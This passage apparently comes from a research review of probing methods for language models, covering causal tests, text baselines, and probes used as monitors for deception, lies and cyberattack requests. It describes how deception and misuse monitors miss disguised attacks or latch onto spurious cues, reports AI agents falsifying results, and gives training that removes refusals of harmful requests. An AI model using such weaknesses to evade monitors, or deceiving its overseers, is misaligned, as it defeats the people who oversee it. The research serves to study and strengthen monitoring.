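It is less clear that these features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 before deletion. Deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the removal of evidence for truth. But a model that followed the instruction to deceive would answer "False" to statements it represents as true, so removing evidence for truth should push it towards "True". Some of the features may instead encode a tendency to answer "True". Either explanation is hard to confirm because the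 model followed the instruction poorly.

### Perfect decoding with a local effect

A property can be equally decodable across a network even when the effects of an intervention vary from one part to another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models trained on both text and images use something learned from images even when solving problems in text alone.

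Subtracting the average embedding of image tokens from that of text tokens gives a direction in Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta. Deleting this direction at layer 5 while the model worked on text lowered its accuracy by 27.6 points on a task of deciding whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. On a comparison task, evaluating logical expressions made up of words such as "True", "and" and "not", the same deletion raised accuracy by 5.6 points. Deleting the direction at layer 20 had no detectable effect on the movement task.

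A linear probe predicted which of the two tasks a prompt came from with 100 percent accuracy at all 32 layers. Telling the tasks apart is trivial because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the two kinds of prompt have different vocabularies. Knowing which task a prompt belongs to is also different from having the spatial information needed to solve it. The result shows that a perfect probe score doesn't indicate at which layers an intervention will matter, but it can't show that the model ignores decodable spatial information at the other layers.

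The accuracies also complicate the spatial interpretation. Chameleon-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no movement task fell from 42.0 percent, already below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, to 14.4 percent. A model that had only lost track of the movements could still guess and get about half the answers right. Chameleon-7B must often have given no valid answer or been wrong in a systematic way, so at least part of the effect was probably on how it answered. Random directions had no comparable effect, so the direction does affect the model's answers, whatever it encodes.

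Two other models show dissociations that don't depend on comparing layers. For each, Zhang and colleagues limited a probe to the single direction that they later deleted:

- In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe could tell the two tasks apart only 54.0 percent of the time at layer 8, whereas probes on random directions averaged 82.5 percent. Yet deleting the direction there lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, from 82.2 percent, and left a logical task almost unchanged.
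- BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and for generating images. On the direction for its understanding pathway, the probe reached 72.9 percent at layer 27, clearly better than on random directions. But deleting this direction had no selective effect on spatial tasks.

A direction can therefore strongly affect the model's answer even if a probe learns little from it, or have little effect even if the probe learns a lot. These comparisons, too, measure how well the probe identifies the task, which may be unrelated to what the direction contributes to the answer.

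Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on a property that the movement task does involve, whether the endpoint lies ahead of or behind the starting point. They used only movement prompts, so the probes couldn't rely on differences between tasks. The probes were between 82.5 and 90.4 percent accurate across ten models, compared with 67 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The probe for Emu3 was the most accurate, although Emu3 itself answered only 12 to 18 percent of the same questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Emu3 has the necessary information and fails to use it. But in Emu3 and most of the other models, the probe was most accurate at the first layer, so a simpler explanation may be that it relied on clues in the prompt's wording and computed part of the answer itself.

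### Steering a model with a probe's direction

Instead of deleting a direction, one can add it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, did this while training models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. The training changes the model's weights so that texts about the unwanted knowledge produce different activations. For such a text, the target is

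$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + c\,\hat{w},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the rescaled weight vector of a logistic regression probe and $c$ sets the strength. A second part of the loss keeps the activations for other texts where they were.

One of the probes distinguished truthful from untruthful answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The table shows how much the models' average scores on other TruthfulQA questions changed when the training target used the probe's direction and when it used a random direction.

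| Model | Type of question | Probe's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Open-ended | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Multiple choice | +6.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Open-ended | +12.7 | +0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Multiple choice | +6.6 | +0.4 |

A direction for refusing requests had a much larger effect. Llama-3-8B refused 3.8 percent of harmless requests before the training, 100 percent after training to add the probe's direction, and 4.8 percent after training to add a random one. When Dang and colleagues trained the model to remove the probe's direction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1 to 1.9 percent. Removing a random direction left them at 98.1 percent, but this is a weak control. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most activations, so removing it hardly changes the training target. Adding a random direction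 is a fairer control because it moves the target as far as adding the probe's direction does.

These results are good evidence that a direction found by a probe can control behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the original model, because training changed its weights and the new model may use the direction differently. Dang and colleagues also added directions while the original models were running, without any training, and larger additions consistently improved their TruthfulQA scores. This shows that the rest of the model responds to the direction, but not that it relied on the direction before the addition. In a 2024 study that Jiang cites, Makelov and colleagues show that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, which changes the model's output as if the intervention had altered the property that the model uses.

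### Whether ease of extraction predicts use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested a more direct link between how easily a probe can extract a feature and whether a model uses it in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They fine-tuned language models on classification tasks in which one feature always determined the correct label and a second, spurious feature usually occurred with it, so a model could do well on most training examples by using either. They then tested the models on examples with only one of the features to see which one each model had learned to rely on.

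Lovering and colleagues used two quantities to predict whether a fine-tuned model would rely on the correct feature or a spurious one. The first was how easy the two features were to extract before fine-tuning, relative to each other, as measured by codelength. The second was the share of training examples where the spurious feature appears without the correct one. Both quantities mattered, in synthetic data and in natural language. A few of these counterexamples were enough for the model to rely on the correct feature if it was relatively easy to extract, but more were needed if the spurious feature was much easier.

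This is the best evidence that ease of extraction measures something relevant to the network itself as well as to the researcher's probe. It is also compatible with Ravichander and colleagues' finding that their networks encoded properties that did not help with the task. Ease of extraction seems to influence which of several useful features a network adopts in further training, but an easily extracted feature still has to be useful to be adopted.

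In a trained network, how easily a probe reads a property is a less reliable guide to the property's causal influence. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a transformer, on the bracket task, then trained a probe at every layer and deleted the probe's direction from that layer. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8 percent, but deleting its direction reduced performance most at layer 7, by 30.2 points. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, at 99.0 percent, but deleting its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7 points, compared with 46.3 points at layer 19.

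Deleting a single direction usually leaves the property decodable, so these figures measure how sensitive the network is to that direction, not how much it relies on nesting depth. One explanation for the pattern is that a network may do most of its computation with a property before the property is easiest to decode. By the last few layers, the result may be spread over many directions that a linear output layer can combine, so removing any one of them has little effect.

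## Choosing a probe for a given purpose

The best layer to probe depends on the researcher's goal. In Pythia-160M, a probe read nesting depth best at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) argue more generally in *Probing artificial neural networks* that the research goal should determine a probe's design, and that researchers should state that goal.

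Researchers can use a probe of any complexity to test whether a property can be predicted from a representation at all. If they want to find out whether later parts of the network could easily use the property, the probe should imitate those parts. Most transformations between the layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a linear probe may imitate them poorly. When the goal is to discover how a network arranges information, a good fit is more interesting if the probe has a simple form.

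Ivanova and colleagues prefer to compare two sets of properties with an *encoder*, which predicts the activations from the properties, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the properties from the activations. Suppose that 90 of 100 equally variable activations copy one property and the other ten copy an unrelated one. An ordinary probe recovers both properties without error, but with an encoder, the first property explains 90 percent of the variation in the activations and the second explains 10 percent.

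The goal doesn't always determine which probe to use. Ivanova and colleagues see no theoretical reason to limit the complexity of a probe used to guide causal interventions, and they note that nobody had systematically shown that simple probes are better at finding the features a network uses. They also don't discuss monitoring, which uses a probe to check a deployed model for signs of misuse or deception. The table applies their principle to monitoring and three other purposes.

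| Purpose | Criterion that decides | Control | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish that information is present | Accuracy or cross-entropy of the best available probe | Classifiers that see only the input text | This probe did not find it with this much data |
| Compare layers or models | Ease of extraction for a stated observer | Same probe and data, equal dimensions, control tasks | No difference for this observer; another may find one |
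| Explain behaviour | Causal influence | Random directions, and a check on what the edit changed | The network does not use the property, or the edit missed the copy it uses |
| Monitor a deployed model | Missed cases at a tolerable rate of false alarms, on data unlike the training set | Text classifiers and language models that do the same job | No alarm, which is weak evidence of safety on unfamiliar inputs |

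### Establishing that information is present

If a network preserves all the information in its input text, a strong enough probe can recover anything the text determines, even if the network does not compute it. Neuroscientists call this pitfall "decoding from the retina", because a classifier can identify objects from the retina's signals even though the retina does not recognise them. A probe's success is therefore informative only if simpler predictors cannot do as well from the text alone.

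Sion (2026, *Before the Choice*) tested whether a model that chooses between two routes also represents the route it rejects. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B a description of a small graph and used a probe to predict the second stop on the rejected route from the activations just before the answer. The probe's original target was the endpoint of that route, but in all 300 pilot graphs this was the endpoint with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could have found it just by comparing numbers.

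The final test used pairs of graphs with different rejected routes, and the probe had to be right about both. With six candidates per graph, random guessing would succeed in about 2.8 percent of pairs. The probe succeeded in 2.0 percent of 293 pairs, while a classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5 percent.

The probe identified candidates by fixed vectors for their names, and Sion later found that these vectors failed to recover even some names printed in the prompt, so the negative result doesn't show that Gemma ignores the rejected route. A negative result means more if the same probe can find something known to be there. A follow-up experiment passed such checks and reached 52.1 percent accuracy, but the difference from the 50 percent expected by guessing could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Sion still treats this as a limit on what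 the probe could detect, not as proof of absence.

### Baselines that use only the text

Text baselines vary in how much of a probe's score they account for, and the share can be high. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) describes probes that sort questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of cognitive difficulty used in education, with 90 percent accuracy. A classifier that saw only weighted word counts reached 73 percent, against 16.7 percent for guessing, so word counts account for about three quarters of the probes' improvement over chance.

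A harder test uses inputs whose wording points to the wrong answer. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predict which capabilities a request to a language model requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 79 percent of the targeted labels right, compared with about 62 percent for classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings.

The result can also depend on when the probe reads the model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes that predicted whether a model would intervene beat a text classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned, and by a wide margin afterwards. But the classifier used only the prompt, and the model's written reasoning may state or strongly suggest the decision. A classifier that also reads the reasoning would be a fairer comparison for the later probes.

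A sufficiently powerful text classifier would always match the probe, so when a probe outperforms text-classifier baselines, that is evidence about how easy the information is to extract. A stricter control uses pairs of inputs that have different correct answers but are identical in all the information available to the baseline. Sion proves that the baseline then gets at most half of the answers right, however powerful it is. This control rules out only the cues that are the same within each pair.

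If a probe used as a monitor only ties with the text baseline, the text classifier would do the job equally well. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) cites a critique which found that simple text features matched probes at detecting malicious inputs. It then tests whether the same is true for probes that predict when a safety classifier will be wrong, and finds that it is not. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29 to 81 percent of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while text features caught 7 to 56 percent and were at least 21.6 points behind every time.

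### Comparing layers and models

Comparing representations requires the same type of probe for each, and *Does My Representation Capture X?* adds that the representations should have the same number of dimensions where possible. Probes on smaller representations may reach their best accuracy at a lower complexity, which makes the smaller representation look better if the researcher tries only simple probes. A ranking of representations is more convincing if it holds across a range of probe complexities.

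Ranking models by how much structure they have learned, instead of choosing a property to probe for, can go wrong, as Li (2026) shows in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training set.) Li generated two sets of sequences. Each sequence had a long background and a short ending, in which the last token could indicate whether two symbols belonged to the same group. Set A had a very regular background, but only 10 percent of its endings were informative. Set B had a less regular background, and 95 percent of its endings were informative.

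Li trained small transformers on each set and scored them by how well they predicted the next token, as a proxy for the total structure learned. The models trained on A scored better for all three random seeds. Li then used MLP probes to predict the last token in sequences with altered backgrounds. The probes were more accurate on the models trained on B for two seeds, by 47 and 25 points, and less accurate by 0.6 points for the third.

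Part of this difference may come from the data, because if A's test sequences are as rarely informative as its training sequences, no probe can be expected to get more than about 54 percent of them right. But the gaps were just as large when Li trained and tested the probes only on informative sequences. When Li made the endings equally informative in both sets, A kept its lead in structure and the average gap in accuracy shrank to 0.6 points, so the structure score was mostly measuring the background. The experiment is small and synthetic, but it shows that a score which ignores a property can rank models in the wrong order for that property. It doesn't show that such scores are useless.

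### Explaining behaviour

When researchers want to know whether a model uses a property, they should choose a probe mainly by whether it lets them test the property's causal influence on the model's output. The probe's accuracy matters only because they have to find the property before they can change it. They also need evidence that the edit changed the property thoroughly before concluding that the model doesn't use it, and evidence that the edit didn't affect other properties before concluding that it does.

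Even a clean positive result doesn't show how the network uses the information. In an example from Ivanova and colleagues, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer hurts the network's performance, although the layers that process parts of speech may come much later.

### Why monitors need new data

A monitor can rely on a spurious cue as long as the cue keeps working, but users, topics and formats change after deployment, and attackers look for inputs that the monitor will miss. Accuracy on held-out data from the training source doesn't measure how well a monitor performs under these changes and attacks. It also often fails to distinguish the candidate probes, because several score close to 100 percent.

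In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed to generalise in elementary ways, for example to negated statements (recounted in Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*). A probe might detect that "Paris" and "France" belong together instead of detecting truth. It would then label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, so a probe with perfect accuracy on plain statements would have zero accuracy on negated ones.

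Testing a probe on new topics is not enough to show that it detects what it is meant to detect. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have recognised the template.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates truth from properties that usually accompany it. Its tests on Llama 3.3 70B include false statements to which the model assigns high probability, that fit the beliefs of a character it is playing, or that comply with its instructions. One probe, trained on role-play, had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.82 on two tests with characters who contradict the facts, but only 0.39 to 0.72 on the three tests where truth conflicts with these other cues. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.956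 on one test and 0.000 on a different one, where it separated the two classes perfectly but with the labels reversed.

Researchers disagree about how to make deception probes more reliable. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blames narrow training data. Probes on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile after standard training, but after training on text in varied styles, they reached average AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data, for both a small and a large model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that one probe can cover every kind of deception. Their best universal probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit on the gain. The two findings are compatible, since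 a new writing style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception.

### False alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor has to work at a threshold that rarely flags harmless inputs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents that use tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent. At the 2 percent setting, a harmless run of 20 turns would set off at least one false alarm about a third of the time, if false alarms were independent.

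The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their transcripts. The probe was therefore a text classifier built on another model's activations, and it could not have detected a Gemini intention that left no trace in the text.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would give more robust probes, since the autoencoders' features often correspond to recognisable concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. They examined whether adding probes on these features to a set of five standard methods, including logistic regression and MLPs, improved results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on test data.

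Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options did not improve average performance, whether data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner picked a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Logistic regression also performed better than these probes with noisy labels and on eight datasets with altered test inputs. For instance, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it hardly responded to the phrase in other languages.

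Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. When every method used just the last token, probes on sparse-autoencoder features outperformed the baselines on only 2.2 percent of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6 percent when these probes could use all the tokens and the baselines could not. It fell to 8.7 percent once the baselines could also combine tokens.

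### Production probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), is the most detailed account of probes in a commercial product. The team wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless data included questions that resemble such requests, such as how a well-known breach had worked. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on data that included prompts of about 900,000 tokens.

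A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j.$$

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts. If 1,000 tokens of an attack score +5 and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for harmless code. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely, because one misjudged token is enough to trigger the probe. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a harmless prompt of this length would trigger the probe about 59 percent of the time. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise: they take weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and then use the maximum of those averages.

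The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is an average over nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, disguised attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
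| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |

(An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The last two rows are language models with a prompt that asks them to classify the request.)

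Kramár and colleagues write that one of their new probes outperforms all the language models, but their table gives that probe a weighted error of 2.50 percent, higher than Flash's and Pro's. The probes' real advantage is that they add almost no compute, because the deployed model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model does. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.38 percent, but training took 22 times as much compute.

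Rare attacks make even small false-alarm rates a problem. If one short request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. The selected probe, which missed 8.6 percent of short attacks, would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. The probe therefore makes sense as a filter. Kramár and colleagues used the probe to decide clear cases and passed uncertain ones to a language model. Passing 8 percent of cases to Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide. Neither method solves the problem of determined attackers, as the column for disguised attacks shows.

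### A case where the criteria disagree

Suppose an assistant tells a customer whether an item is in stock, and a researcher wants a probe for lies. Let $t$ be +1 if the item is in stock and −1 if not, and let $s$ be +1 if the assistant said it was and −1 if it said it wasn't. The statement is a lie ($y = +1$) exactly when $t$ and $s$ differ, so $y = -ts$. The representation contains four activations, $(t, s, r, g)$. $r$ records whether the prompt told the assistant to deceive customers and agrees with $y$ in 90 percent of cases. $g$ agrees with $y$ in 80 percent of cases and is the only activation that affects the assistant's reply when someone asks whether it lied. All combinations of $t$ and $s$ are equally common, and the errors in $r$ and $g$ are independent of $t$, $s$ and each other.

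| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Information for a linear probe | Replies that change when the researcher flips it | Accuracy if $r$ becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ and $s$, with an MLP | 100% | 0 bits | 0% | 100% |
| $r$ | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0% | 50% |
| $g$ | 80% | 0.28 bits | 100% | 80% |

The MLP is the most accurate of the three options and the best monitor, provided that it learns the product of $t$ and $s$ rather than $r$. If the criterion is ease of decoding, measured by how well a linear probe does with a single activation, $r$ is the best choice. To explain why the assistant admits or denies lying, the researcher needs $g$, even though it is the least accurate. A linear probe on all four activations would give $r$ more weight than $g$ and follow $r$ whenever they disagreed. It would therefore also be 90 percent accurate, and it would fall to chance among customers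 whose prompts contain no information about deception.

Bajwa and Poesio found similar disagreements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared logistic regression with *mass-mean* probes, which need no training because their direction is the difference between the two class averages. Each method either used the last token or averaged over tokens, and logistic regression also had a version that learned how to weight the tokens ("attention"). To test causal influence, they added a direction to the activations and measured how much this shifted the model's own judgement of whether a transcript showed the behaviour.

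| Behaviour | Best AUROC, familiar data | Best AUROC, new data | Largest effect on the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Three probes tied at 1.000 | Logistic regression, average, 0.722 | Mass-mean |
| High-stakes situations | Logistic regression, attention, 0.996 | Logistic regression, average, 0.774 | Mass-mean |
| Sycophancy | Mass-mean, last token, 0.976 | Mass-mean, last token, 0.879 | Logistic regression, attention |

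For high-stakes situations, the best probe is different under each of three criteria. The deception probes also resemble the probe that reads $r$. The two classes in their training data differed only in an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on new data where the classes differed in context but had identical answers, but the best score was 0.706 on data where the classes differed in the answer itself.

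Even the causal result depends on which behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Adding the directions changed the model's judgement of transcripts but mostly had little effect on what it wrote. The main exception was the mass-mean direction for sycophancy. At one strength, it raised the sycophancy of the model's replies to new questions from about 1 to 9.4 on a ten-point scale, as rated by another language model. At that strength, it also made the replies less coherent and shifted the model's own judgement the opposite way. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token probes, so their comparison of directions left out the best detector of sycophancy.
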